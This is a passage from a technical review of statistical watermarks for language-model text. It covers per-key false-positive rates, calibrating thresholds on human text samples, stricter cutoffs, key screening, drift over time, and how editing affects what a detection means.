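| Synthetic textbooks (Cosmopedia) | 10.9 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Enron emails | 7.9 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| European Parliament | 5.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| US legal texts (FreeLaw) | 11.4 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 11.9 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
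| US patents | 14.7 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Python code | 7.5 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Web pages from one topic cluster (Nemotron-CC) | 13.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The average false-positive rate over keys never exceeded 1.00% to two decimal places. Pooling the results from many keys, as most earlier studies did, would therefore have revealed no problem.

For the one-token schemes, a provider has roughly a one-in-ten chance of drawing a key that is bad on a given kind of text. The two four-token schemes had almost no bad keys on ordinary prose, but some on code and on web pages from a single topic cluster. Restricting the web pages to that cluster raised the share of bad keys from 9.6% to 13.7% for red-green lists and from zero to about 5% for SynthID-Text.

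OpenAI's detector isn't public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from its technical report. Under some keys, the rebuilt detector flagged more than twice the intended share of texts on several corpora. OpenAI's own detector may give different results, and the study does not show whether OpenAI's key is a good one.

The pattern was similar with a target of 5%. The share of keys with a false-positive rate above 7.5% reached 12% for the one-token schemes but only about 1% for SynthID-Text and textGrain. Dao and colleagues conclude that virtually all existing schemes can have much higher false-positive rates than advertised. For formula p-values, this conclusion fits the one-token schemes and GaussMark better than the four-token schemes, whose problems were largely confined to repetitive material. SynthID-Text also has a trained detector, which has no formula p-value. When Dao and colleagues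 set its threshold on web text, it did far worse on some corpora.

They did not run the key-resampling test. But where a formula is accurate for random keys, ranking the real key against many fresh keys gives each text nearly the same p-value as the formula. The test would therefore flag nearly the same texts under that real key, so keys that were bad with the formula would also be bad with the test.

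### Why some keys are bad

Many detectors compute a score that Dao and colleagues write as an inner product,

$$T_\xi(x) = \langle a(\xi), b(x)\rangle,$$

where one list of numbers depends only on the key and the other only on the text. For red-green lists with repeats dropped, $b(x)$ has an entry for every possible pair, equal to 1 if the pair occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't. The matching entry of $a(\xi)$ is $1-\gamma$ for a green pair and $-\gamma$ for a red one. The inner product is then the number of green pairs minus the number expected by chance.

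The mean score over a population of texts is $\langle a(\xi), \mu_P\rangle$, where $\mu_P$ is the average of $b(x)$. For red-green lists, $\mu_P$ contains the frequency of each pair. The entries of $a(\xi)$ average zero over random keys, so the mean score does too. Under any one key, however, the mean score is usually nonzero, which shifts the scores of the whole population. GaussMark doesn't use pairs, but the gradients of its texts tend to share a common direction, which takes the place of $\mu_P$.

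A normal approximation shows how little the texts need to share. Let $\rho$ be the average fraction of pairs that two randomly chosen passages have in common, for passages of equal length. If a key's bias is $s$ standard deviations above the average for all keys, its false-positive rate is about

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_\alpha - s\sqrt{\rho}}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a value, and $z_\alpha$ is the cutoff, 2.33 for a target of 1%. In the example with 500 pairs, $\rho = 0.2$, and a key with 34 green shared pairs has $s \approx 2.1$, which again gives about 6%. With $\rho = 0.02$, about 10% of keys have a false-positive rate above 1.5%. An average overlap of only 2% is therefore enough to produce about as many bad keys as the experiment found for one-token schemes. The same formula applies to GaussMark if $\rho$ is the average cosine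 similarity between the gradients of two texts.

If this explanation is right, corpora with similar wording should have the same bad keys. Dao and colleagues found that, for red-green lists, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, corpora that shared more four-token phrases also shared more bad keys. The explanation may also account for the low figures on European Parliament text if that collection mixes languages, because passages in different languages share few pairs.

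They also varied only the context length, keeping the rest of the scheme the same. This experiment used simplified detectors because the official red-green code is too slow for contexts longer than one token. The table gives the percentage of bad keys.

| Text | Red-green, one token | Gumbel-max, one token | Red-green, four tokens | Gumbel-max, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages (C4) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
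| Wikipedia | 10.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Python code | 8.1 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Web pages from one topic cluster | 16.1 | 14.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

With a one-token context, "the" makes up a large share of the contexts in English, and the same nouns follow it in many texts. With a four-token context, two documents share a score only if they have the same five tokens in a row. This is rare in independently written prose but does happen with licence headers and page templates, which explains why bad keys remain in the last two rows. The average correlation between a key's false-positive rates on two corpora fell from about 0.34 to zero for red-green lists, and from 0.33 to 0.01 for Gumbel-max.

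A longer context therefore removes most of this problem on ordinary prose, but edits then destroy the watermark more easily. The average over keys didn't change with context length, so a provider that looked only at the average would see no benefit.

### Other checks across keys

*AutoMark* applied a more sensitive test to every watermark that its AI agents proposed. It drew 1,000 keys and measured each key's false positive rate on 20,000 unwatermarked texts, half of them chatbot replies and half Wikipedia articles in ten languages. At a 1% cutoff, a key failed if its measured rate was above roughly 1.2%, which a key with a true rate of 1% would exceed about 1% of the time through sampling error. The test allowed 5% of keys to be truly bad and rejected a scheme only if clearly more than that failed, or about 90 of the 1,000. It repeated the procedure at cutoffs of 0.1% and 5%.

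With three-token contexts, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text failed this test and TextSeal passed. SynthID-Text had almost no bad keys in the other experiment, but *AutoMark* used a shorter context and counted much smaller excesses, so a scheme could fail its test with hardly any keys above 1.5%. Of the agents' 52 submitted watermarks, 23 would have failed without an added safety factor. For all but one submission, multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough to pass. A collection of patents or essays on one set question might need a larger correction, because its texts overlap more than the mix of chatbot replies and articles in ten languages.

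Another approach lets the cutoff vary with the key. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which start from masked text and can fill in its words in any order. Its watermark divides a text into short units and steers the meaning of each unit towards directions set by the key. The key assigns the same directions to units in the same position in every text. If human sentences share an average direction in the numerical representation of meaning, a fixed key will shift all their scores together.

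The detector ranks each text among human texts of similar length under the same key. If those texts are exchangeable with the one being tested, the key's bias affects them all alike. Ma and colleagues also compare error rates across keys, but finding a rare bad key this way requires testing many keys. If none of 100 randomly drawn keys exceeds its error-rate limit, up to about 3% of all possible keys could still do so, at 95% confidence.

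### A cutoff that protects most keys

A provider can also limit the risk of a bad key by using a stricter cutoff, which requires no human texts. Suppose it wants a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha'$ and accepts a probability $\delta$ of drawing a key that misses this limit. Dao and colleagues prove that a cutoff of $\alpha'\delta$ is strict enough for any test that is valid on average over keys.

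Let $F(\xi)$ be the false-positive rate of key $\xi$ at that cutoff. Its average over keys is at most $\alpha'\delta$. If more than a share $\delta$ of keys had rates above $\alpha'$, those keys alone would push the average above $\alpha'\delta$, even if all the others had a rate of zero. This is Markov's inequality:

$$P_\xi\bigl(F(\xi) > \alpha'\bigr) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi[F(\xi)]}{\alpha'} \le \frac{\alpha'\delta}{\alpha'} = \delta.$$

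They call this guarantee PAC-validity, after the "probably approximately correct" framework in learning theory. To keep the combined risk within a target $\alpha$, they require $\alpha' + \delta \le \alpha$. The cutoff $\alpha'\delta$ is then largest, at $\alpha^2/4$, when $\alpha'$ and $\delta$ both equal $\alpha/2$. For a 1% target, the detector flags a text only if its p-value is at most 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a false-positive rate above 0.5%. A ranking would need at least 39,999 fresh keys to reach a p-value that low.

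In the example with 500 pairs, this raises the cutoff from 147.5 green pairs to about 164. With the key that makes 34 shared pairs green, the detector then flags about 2 passages in 10,000 instead of 6 in 100.

No looser cutoff gives the same guarantee for every detector, even among detectors that are valid for every text. Dao and colleagues prove this by constructing a counterexample. Suppose $\alpha' = \delta = 0.5\%$ and the cutoff is 0.003% instead of 0.0025%. Suppose also that 0.55% of keys are bad, and that the p-values of human texts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.55% under bad keys and from 0.55% to 100% under all others. For any single text, a random key then gives a p-value that is uniform from 0 to 100%, so the detector is valid for every text. But under each bad key, it flags 0.003/0.55, or about 0.545%, of human texts, which exceeds the 0.5% limit, and more than 0.5% of keys are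 bad.

Real keys don't divide so neatly into two groups. By the normal approximation above, even with an overlap of 20%, only about 1 key in 20,000 would have a false-positive rate above 0.5% at the stricter cutoff. The guarantee is useful because it requires no estimate of the overlap, but it is probably far stricter than necessary on ordinary text. In the experiments, no key of any scheme with a formula p-value had a false-positive rate above 1.5% at this cutoff on any corpus.

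The stricter cutoff also misses more watermarked text. Dao and colleagues measured the percentage of unedited, watermarked 1,000-token texts that each detector caught:

| Scheme | Cutoff of 1% | Cutoff of 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green lists | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| TextSeal | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6 | 95.3 |
| GaussMark | 99.4 | 89.4 |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | 97.8 | 93.4 |
| textGrain, reimplemented | 99.9 | 99.9 |

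Different models generated the texts for different schemes, which accounts for some of the variation. When Llama-3.1-8B generated all of them, the loss at 1,000 tokens was small for every scheme. The loss was larger for shorter passages, and few student answers or emails reach 1,000 tokens.

*AutoMark* had published the same argument two months earlier in a slightly different form. It requires that, for any population of texts, at most a share $\beta$ of keys have a false-positive rate above $\alpha$, and it achieves this by multiplying each p-value by $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 5\%$, a nominal 1% cutoff becomes 0.05% for the original p-value. This cutoff is 20 times looser than the one for PAC-validity, mainly because the method allows a one-in-20 chance of a bad key on top of the 1% false-positive rate.

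On replies of 200 to 300 tokens that another model had paraphrased, even this milder correction lowered TextSeal's detection rate from 58% to 38% and SynthID-Text's from 56% to 35%. Averaged across the schemes, it detected 16.3 percentage points fewer paraphrased texts than the smallest correction that passed the test of 1,000 keys. The provider has to choose between a correction that works on the texts it has tried and one that detects fewer watermarked texts but works for a population it has never seen.

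The guarantee covers one population at a time. If a university has 20 departments and the key has a 0.5% chance of being bad for each department's essays, the chance that it is bad for at least one department could be as high as 10%. To keep that chance to at most 0.5%, the university would have to divide $\delta$ by 20 and use a cutoff 20 times stricter.

### Screening keys before use

A provider with a collection of human texts might prefer to test several keys on them and discard the bad ones. *AutoMark* screens keys only to judge a scheme, not to choose a key for use. If a provider chose its key this way, that key would no longer be exchangeable with fresh, unscreened keys.

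The more selective the screen, the larger the possible error. If a random key passes with probability $\pi$, then for any text that played no part in the screening, the chance of a false positive under a key that passed is at most $\alpha/\pi$. In the worst case, every key that would flag the text passes. Discarding 10% of keys can therefore raise a 1% chance to at most 1.11%. Choosing the best of 50 keys gives a bound of $50\alpha$, which is 50% for a 1% cutoff and too high to be useful.

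A screen that discards keys only for flagging too many human texts is safer than these bounds suggest. In red-green lists and Gumbel-max, the keyed numbers for different pairs are independent, and raising any of them can only raise a text's score. Higher numbers therefore make a text more likely to be flagged and the key less likely to pass the screen. By Harris's inequality, a standard result in probability, flagging a given text and passing the screen can't be positively correlated. So for every text, a key that passes the screen is no more likely to produce a false positive than an unscreened key.

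The ranking is no longer exact under such a screen but remains valid. This argument does not cover the earlier selection, in which researchers kept whichever of 50 keys gave p-values closest to uniform, because that rule can also reject a key for flagging too few texts.

Choosing a key for its detection power is riskier. In *AutoMark*'s early experiments, an agent picked the key that did best on a public test set, and its watermark appeared to survive paraphrasing in 100% of texts, compared with 92% under the worst of five random keys. Choosing a key this way could also increase false positives if the key did well by giving high scores to phrases that both models and people use often.

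Screening every fresh key the same way would restore exchangeability. With 999 fresh keys and 10,000 human texts, that means scoring about ten million key-text pairs, plus more for the keys that fail. The provider could do this once and reuse the screened keys for later tests.

Screening a key still protects only texts that resemble those used in the screen. With a one-token context, a key's false-positive rates on different corpora are moderately correlated, so screening on news articles gives some protection to essays. With a four-token context, the correlation is close to zero, so a key that passed on news articles is about as likely as any other to have a high false-positive rate on Python code.

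## Setting the threshold from a sample of human text

A provider whose key flags too much human writing can keep the key and raise the threshold. The provider scores a sample of human texts under the key and flags a new text only if it scores higher than nearly all of them. This corrects for the key's bias, but the false-positive rate now depends on how closely the sample resembles the texts that people later submit.

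### Ranking one text among others

The detector fixes the key $k$ and scores $n$ human texts, which gives $S_1, \dots, S_n$. It scores the new text with the same statistic. If that score is $S$, the calibrated p-value, also called a conformal p-value, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n + 1}.$$

If 6 of 999 human texts score at least as high as the new text, the p-value is (6 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.007. The calculation is the same as in the key-resampling test, except that the key stays fixed and the comparison scores come from the human texts.

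The proof also follows the earlier one, with texts and keys trading places. Suppose that, for the key in use, the $n$ sample texts and the new text are exchangeable. The detector applies one fixed function to all of them, so their scores are exchangeable too. Without ties, the new text is equally likely to hold each of the $n + 1$ ranks, and

$$P(\hat p \le \alpha \mid K = k) = \frac{\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

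Ties can only lower this probability. The proof requires exchangeable texts, but it doesn't require a random key, a good hash function or independent token scores, so even a memorable phrase could serve as the key. Exchangeability is much harder to achieve for texts than for keys, because a provider can draw 999 keys from the same distribution as the real one but can't draw 999 essays from the distribution that produced a particular student's essay.

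The sample must also not be used to choose the key. If a provider screens keys on 10,000 texts and then calibrates on the same 10,000, the chosen key will tend to give those texts unusually low scores. The threshold will then be too low for new texts, so the provider needs a separate sample for calibration.

Calibration can correct the cutoff in the earlier example with 500 pairs per passage. The formula's cutoff of 148 green pairs flagged about 6% of passages under the key that made 34 of the 100 shared pairs green. In a large sample of similar passages, only 1% would have about 155 or more green pairs, so the calibrated detector would use that cutoff instead. Under a key that makes the expected 25 shared pairs green, calibration would lower the cutoff from 148 to about 146, and the detector would catch slightly more watermarked text.

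### What the guarantee averages over

The 1% limit on false positives holds on average over random draws of both the sample and the new text. A provider usually draws one sample and keeps the resulting threshold, which may give a false positive rate above 1%.

With 99 human texts and a 1% cutoff, the detector flags a new text only if it scores higher than all 99. If none of the 99 happens to come from the top 2% of the population, the detector's false-positive rate is above 2%. The chance of this is $0.98^{99}$, or about 14%. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the standard deviation of the realised false-positive rate as roughly

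$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}.$$

At a 1% target, the threshold's false positive rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points if the sample has 500 human texts and 0.1 if it has 10,000. A large sample therefore keeps the sampling error small.

A larger sample doesn't remove differences in false-positive rates between groups, because the guarantee covers only the population as a whole. If 90% of a school's essays come from native English speakers and 10% from other students, a detector that flags 0.2% of the first group's essays and 8.2% of the second's has an overall false-positive rate of 1%. Similarly, a student whose favourite phrases happen to score high under the key may face a false accusation with every essay, even if the school's overall rate is 1%.

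### The trained detector for SynthID-Text

For some detectors, no formula gives the p-value. SynthID-Text's mean score follows a known distribution when the bits are fair, but Google DeepMind's public code for the scheme, *synthid-text*, also includes a Bayesian detector, which the company describes as more powerful. This detector is trained on examples to turn a text's bits into a score for how likely the text is to be watermarked. The distribution of that score on human text depends on the detector's training, so no standard curve describes it.

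According to Google's *SynthID* page for developers, the detector can report that a text is watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. The user sets two thresholds to get the rates of false positives and missed watermarks they want. If several models share a watermark, the detector's training examples must include text from all of them.

When Dao and colleagues set a 1% threshold using web text, the trained detector caught 100.0% of unedited watermarked texts of 1,000 tokens, while the mean score with its formula caught 97.8%. The key-resampling test could also be used with the trained detector, because it works with any statistic, although Dao and colleagues call calibration the only way to set that detector's threshold. A provider could rank the trained score under the real key among its scores under fresh keys, as long as the training did not treat the real key differently. This seems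 feasible, since Dao and colleagues trained the detector once and used it with all 1,000 of their keys. The p-values would then be valid for every text, though with an unlucky key, the test could still flag too many.

Google and Anthropic have not published the details of the detectors they run or the thresholds they use. Dao and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that Google uses a version of the Bayesian detector, because the original SynthID-Text paper concentrates on it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives no threshold for Claude's version of the scheme. To use Anthropic's detection service, people have to apply through a form linked from its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Test results for the public detector therefore show how it can fail, but not the false-positive rate of either company's service.

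### A threshold from web pages, tried on other text

Dao and colleagues set a threshold for each of their 1,000 keys using 10,000 passages from C4, a collection of general web pages. They then tested the thresholds on different C4 passages and on ten other corpora, with a 1% target. As before, they called a key bad on a corpus if it flagged more than 1.5% of the texts.

| Text | Trained SynthID-Text detector: average false-positive rate (%) | Trained SynthID-Text detector: bad keys (%) | Red-green lists: bad keys (%) | GaussMark: bad keys (%) | SynthID-Text mean score: bad keys (%) |
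|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages (C4) | 1.12 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia | 0.40 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Synthetic textbooks | 0.33 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 0.1 |
| Web pages from one topic cluster | 0.43 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| US patents | 1.29 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Scientific papers | 2.04 | 95.3 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 7.65 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
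| Enron emails | 10.69 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| European Parliament | 20.41 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| US legal texts | 20.76 | 100.0 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| Python code | 34.12 | 100.0 | 23.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

On held-out C4 passages, calibration almost eliminated bad keys, as the proof implies, including for red-green lists, where nearly 10% of keys had been bad under the formula. On other text, the trained detector's false-positive rate ranged from a third of the target to 34 times the target. With a 5% target, the detector flagged 70% of the Python files and 55% of the European Parliament texts.

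Whatever the key, the trained score must run higher, or vary more, on unwatermarked code than on unwatermarked web pages. The test was too lenient with every key on five of the corpora, whereas bad luck in choosing keys would have made it too strict with some and too lenient with others.

The number of scored tokens may be part of the reason. An average over fewer tokens varies more, and Google DeepMind's code comes with advice to compute thresholds at specific lengths when using a mean-score detector. Suppose a provider sets a threshold on the raw mean score that flags 1% of 1,000-token human texts. At 250 tokens, the score's standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold flags about 12% of human texts. SynthID-Text skips repeated contexts, so a repetitive program file may have far fewer scored tokens than its length suggests. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from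 other differences between the corpora.

For red-green lists, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, the problem does lie with individual keys. On Python code, calibration raised the share of bad red-green keys from 7.5% to 23.8%. Dao and colleagues explain that calibration removes a key's bias on C4, which may differ from its bias on code. In the example with 500 pairs, suppose a key makes only 16 of the 100 shared pairs in web pages green. Calibration then lowers the cutoff to about 137. If another genre has 100 shared pairs of its own and the key makes the expected 25 of them green, the detector flags about 9% of passages in that genre, compared with 0.5% under the formula's cutoff.

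A short calculation shows when calibration helps. Let $B$ be a key's bias on the sample and $B'$ its bias on the text under test, both with variance $\sigma^2$ over keys and with correlation $r$. Calibration subtracts $B$, which leaves a bias with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(B' - B) = 2(1 - r)\sigma^2.$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $r$ exceeds one half. For red-green lists, the average correlation between a key's false-positive rates on two corpora was about 0.34. If the biases have a similar correlation, calibrating on one corpus usually makes the detector less reliable on another.

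SynthID-Text's mean score and textGrain had few bad keys before calibration, and calibration changed little. With a formula p-value, the SynthID-Text watermark had bad keys on Python code about 4% of the time before calibration and 5% after, so the watermark itself does not explain the trained detector's failure.

### Drift from one year to the next

Even a sample from the right source goes out of date. Dao and colleagues took one snapshot from FineWeb, a collection of web text, for each year from 2013 to 2025. They calibrated each key on 10,000 texts from one year and tested it on each later year.

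For red-green lists, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, the share of bad keys grew steadily with the number of years between the two samples. GaussMark was less affected, and the shares for SynthID-Text's mean score and textGrain stayed close to the level expected from sampling error. The trained SynthID-Text detector deteriorated fastest. Recent snapshots presumably contain chatbot text, which may have changed the web's typical wording. But chatbot text can't carry the watermark of a key the researchers drew at random, so flagging it is still a false positive.

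A provider can recalibrate every year, but each time it needs recent texts that it knows do not carry its watermark. Such texts become harder to find as more people write with its model. Any watermarked texts in the sample would raise the threshold and make the detector miss more watermarked text, though for someone facing an accusation, a miss is safer than a false positive.

Dao and colleagues recommend against using calibrated detectors where a false positive would do serious harm. They argue that no sample is exchangeable with everything a public detector receives, from translations to product reviews. The proof that the stricter cutoff protects most keys doesn't apply to these detectors, because it requires p-values that are valid on average over keys for any text.

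### When the formula is wrong

The argument against calibration is weaker when the kind of text the detector will receive is known in advance, and weaker still when the available formula is known to be wrong. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark of the second kind for diffusion language models. The key divides the vocabulary into three classes of equal size, called colours. At each position, the colour of the token two places earlier determines which colour the sampler favours. The detector compares the share of tokens that have the favoured colour with the one third expected by chance.

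TANGO tends to give words with similar meanings the same colour so that the watermark survives synonym swaps. But the three colours aren't equally common in natural text. Under the default key for LLaDA, one of the two models tested, they account for 32%, 29% and 39% of the tokens. The colours of nearby words are also correlated, so the match rate for human text need not be one third.

Arabi and colleagues checked this on unwatermarked text. Random strings of tokens fitted the formula well for both models, LLaDA and Dream. Natural text had an average $z$ of −0.46 with LLaDA's colouring and +1.07 with Dream's. None of 500 texts exceeded $z = 4$ for LLaDA, but 3 of 300 did for Dream, compared with about 0.01 expected under the normal curve. If the scores are roughly normal, a formula cutoff of 1% would flag about 0.5% of natural text with LLaDA's colouring and 13% with Dream's.

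They therefore recommend setting the threshold separately for each model on its own unwatermarked text. Decorrelating the dimensions of the word representations behind the colouring reduced Dream's average $z$ to 0.67 but did not remove the shift. An earlier design that grouped words more tightly by meaning had much higher false-positive rates, 60% with two colours and 30.5% with three. In each case, a key-resampling test would still be valid if it rebuilt the colouring for each fresh key, but the provider would have to sort the whole vocabulary hundreds of times.

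Calibration can also work across many keys when the human sample resembles the text being tested. *DenMark* ranks each text among human texts of similar length, grouped into bins 25 tokens wide. Ma and colleagues tested it with 100 random keys at a 1% target. The false-positive rate averaged 0.61% with LLaDA (0.96% for the worst key) and 0.63% with Dream (0.98% for the worst key). *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) extends calibration to detectors that check a text continuously as it arrives.

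### Essays with permitted help

A sample can also define a null hypothesis that no formula covers, such as that a student used a model only to correct grammar. Many teachers allow this but don't let students use a model to write the essay. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, simulated this rule with watermarking models. Only 4% of purely human essays had a watermark p-value below 0.05, but 25.5% of essays with permitted grammar corrections did. The detector was working correctly, because those corrections contain some watermark, but it tests for any watermarked text, and the teacher wants to know whether the student broke the rule.

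In this method, the teacher collects past essays, edits them in the permitted way and records their watermark p-values. A new essay's calibrated p-value is the rank of its watermark p-value among these. The null hypothesis is then that the student followed the rules. The sample has to match the new essay in assignment, students, permitted edits and, ideally, the model that made the edits.

Xie and colleagues tested this on 8,884 essays by non-native English speakers on eight set questions. Two small models edited the essays under seven instructions, from correcting spelling to expanding the essay. With samples of 30, 50 or 200 essays and a 5% target, the average false-positive rate stayed around or below 5%. When the rules allowed only grammar corrections, the detector caught nearly all essays that a model had expanded. With a sample of 30 essays, it caught fewer than half of those in which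 the model had also rewritten awkward sentences.

A teacher of small classes may have a few essays from each of many assignments. Essays on one assignment resemble each other, so 200 essays from 20 assignments are not exchangeable with an essay on a new one. Xie and colleagues give each assignment equal weight instead. If assignment $j$ has $n_j$ essays with watermark p-values $s_{j,i}$, and the new essay's watermark p-value is $s$, the calibrated p-value over $J$ assignments is

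$$\hat p = \frac{1}{J+1}\left[1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{\#\{i : s_{j,i} \le s\}}{n_j}\right].$$

This method requires the assignments to be exchangeable with each other, and the essays to be exchangeable within each assignment. With $J$ assignments, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(J+1)$, so a 5% cutoff needs at least 19 assignments, however many essays each one has. The method controlled false positives in a test on 385 essays covering 273 topics. Most topics had only one or two essays, so the test provides little evidence about classes where 20 students answer the same question.

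The simulations also had a model edit each finished essay once, but students use such tools repeatedly as they write. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that teachers could build samples for every model their students might use.

### A separate sample for each kind of text

If code and essays need different thresholds, a provider can calibrate each one separately. Delbianco and colleagues propose doing this for every combination of language, subject, length, model version, key and expected amount of editing. The same proof applies within each category, so the 1% limit holds for each category as well as for the overall mix.

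They also compute two p-values for each text by ranking its score among those of unwatermarked texts and again among those of watermarked texts. The first, $p_0$, is small when the score is unusually high for unwatermarked text, and the second, $p_1$, is small when the score is unusually low for watermarked text. In their example, the cutoffs are 1% for $p_0$ and 10% for $p_1$, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed watermark.

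| $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Report |
|---|---|---|
| at or below its cutoff | above its cutoff | watermark supported |
| above its cutoff | at or below its cutoff | watermark not supported |
| above its cutoff | above its cutoff | inconclusive, because the text fits both samples |
| at or below its cutoff | at or below its cutoff | inconclusive, because the text fits neither sample |

Delbianco and colleagues tested the idea on simulated tokens with a one-round version of SynthID-Text's tournament. Across six categories, the detector wrongly reported a watermark in 0.86% to 1.05% of unwatermarked texts and wrongly ruled one out in 9.4% to 10.0% of watermarked texts. More results became inconclusive as editing increased, but both error rates stayed close to their limits. With 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200.

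These results come from data that were exchangeable by design, except in one experiment where the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens but compared the texts with unedited samples. The detector then wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of watermarked texts, instead of 10%. An error in the category for unwatermarked text could be just as large in the other direction, as the Python results show.

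Someone also has to choose the category before seeing the score. Otherwise an accuser could try a student's essay as "academic prose", "informal prose" and "short answer" and report whichever gave the lowest p-value. Each category needs at least 99 unwatermarked texts before a p-value can be as low as 1%. Ten genres, five length ranges and four languages make 200 categories, which would need at least 19,800 texts, all scored again for each new key. Reducing the threshold's sampling error to half a percentage point would take about four times as many texts.

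### Reweighting a sample that doesn't match

A provider that knows how its sample differs from the texts it will receive can adjust the ranking. Each sample text gets a weight $w_i$, which is the ratio of its probability in the new population to its probability in the sampled one. If the new text has weight $w$, the calibrated p-value becomes

$$\hat p = \frac{w + \sum_{i:\,S_i \ge S} w_i}{w + \sum_i w_i}.$$

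Suppose a sample contains 900 news articles and 100 program files, but half of the texts people submit are programs. To match that mix, each article gets a weight of 5/9 and each program a weight of 5. If only three articles and two programs in the sample score at least as high as a submitted program, the weights raise its p-value from 0.006 to 0.017, and a detector with a 1% cutoff no longer flags it.

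Reweighting works if only the proportions of each genre have changed. News articles and programs must still be like those in the sample, and a sample with no programs can't be reweighted to represent them. Delbianco and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only if the weights are known or estimated accurately. Even then, the guarantee applies to the new mix as a whole, not to each genre within it.

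Xie and colleagues tried reweighting for classes with few non-native speakers. Non-native speakers' essays needed more corrections, so permitted editing left a stronger watermark in them. They had 385 essays by native speakers but assumed that a teacher would have only 5, 15 or 30 by non-native speakers. They weighted each essay by how much more common its watermark p-value was among non-native speakers than in the whole sample. They estimated the distribution of p-values for non-native speakers by shifting the whole sample's distribution to match either the average or a low quantile of the small group.

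The table shows the percentage of essays each method flagged among those by non-native speakers who followed rules that allowed grammar corrections. The target was 5%.

| Non-native essays in the sample | Ranked among non-native essays only | Ranked among all essays, unweighted | Weighted, quantile shift | Weighted, average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
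| 30 | 3.4 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Pooling all the essays gave these students a false-positive rate more than twice the intended one. Weighting reduced the excess but never removed it, which is unsurprising because the weights depend on a distribution that the teacher has too few essays to measure. Ranking an essay against only 5 or 15 essays by non-native writers can't flag it at a 5% cutoff, because the lowest possible p-values are 1/6 and 1/16.

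The threshold set from the small matching sample of 30 essays did better than the one set from the large adjusted sample. It kept false positives to 3.4% and caught 99.9% of the essays that a model had expanded. When the rules allowed a model to smooth the transitions between sentences, it caught only 68% of the expanded essays. The weighted methods caught about 85%, but they wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the students who had followed the rules.

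## Editing, quotation and mixed authorship

A watermark test can correctly detect that a text depends on the key and still mislead a teacher about who wrote it, as the essays with permitted grammar corrections showed. The null hypothesis concerns only the key, so what a small p-value implies about the writer depends on how the text was produced. For example, if a scientist has Claude translate her own paper, the translation depends on Claude's key, although the ideas are hers.

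### Edits by people and tools without a watermark

When a friend shortens an essay, or a grammar checker without a watermark corrects it, the edits don't depend on the key, so the edited essay is as independent of the key as the draft was. The key-resampling guarantee applies to any text the detector receives, so at most a share $\alpha$ of random keys would flag the edited version. If the real key flags it, the result is a false positive and is not evidence about the writer.

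A large p-value doesn't show that a person wrote the text, either. According to Anthropic's help page, six of its older models may not reliably leave a watermark when a user changes certain sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely choices. An essay generated by one of these models with those settings changed could be as independent of the key as one written by a person.

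A calibrated p-value instead tests the hypothesis that the new text is exchangeable with the sample. If the sample contains unedited essays and the new essay has been edited with a grammar checker, this hypothesis is false even though the new essay is independent of the key. A small p-value could then reflect the grammar checker's style. The provider could run the sample through the same grammar checker, but only if it knew which one the writer had used.

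Popular tools could also affect the other tests indirectly. If thousands of writers accept the same suggested phrases, their texts share more pairs, and the false-positive rate under a fixed key can differ more from its average.

### Watermarked text after a person edits it

When someone edits a watermarked answer, the null hypothesis that the text is independent of the watermark key is false, so a large p-value is a false negative. A small p-value correctly rejects the null, and the reader can conclude that the provider's model probably supplied some of the wording. The test does not measure how much the person changed or checked.

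A small edit can change a text's meaning and leave the watermark almost intact. With a four-token context, inserting "not" into a 200-token passage can reverse its main claim but affects at most five scores. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) warns that attackers can use such edits to attribute harmful text to a provider.

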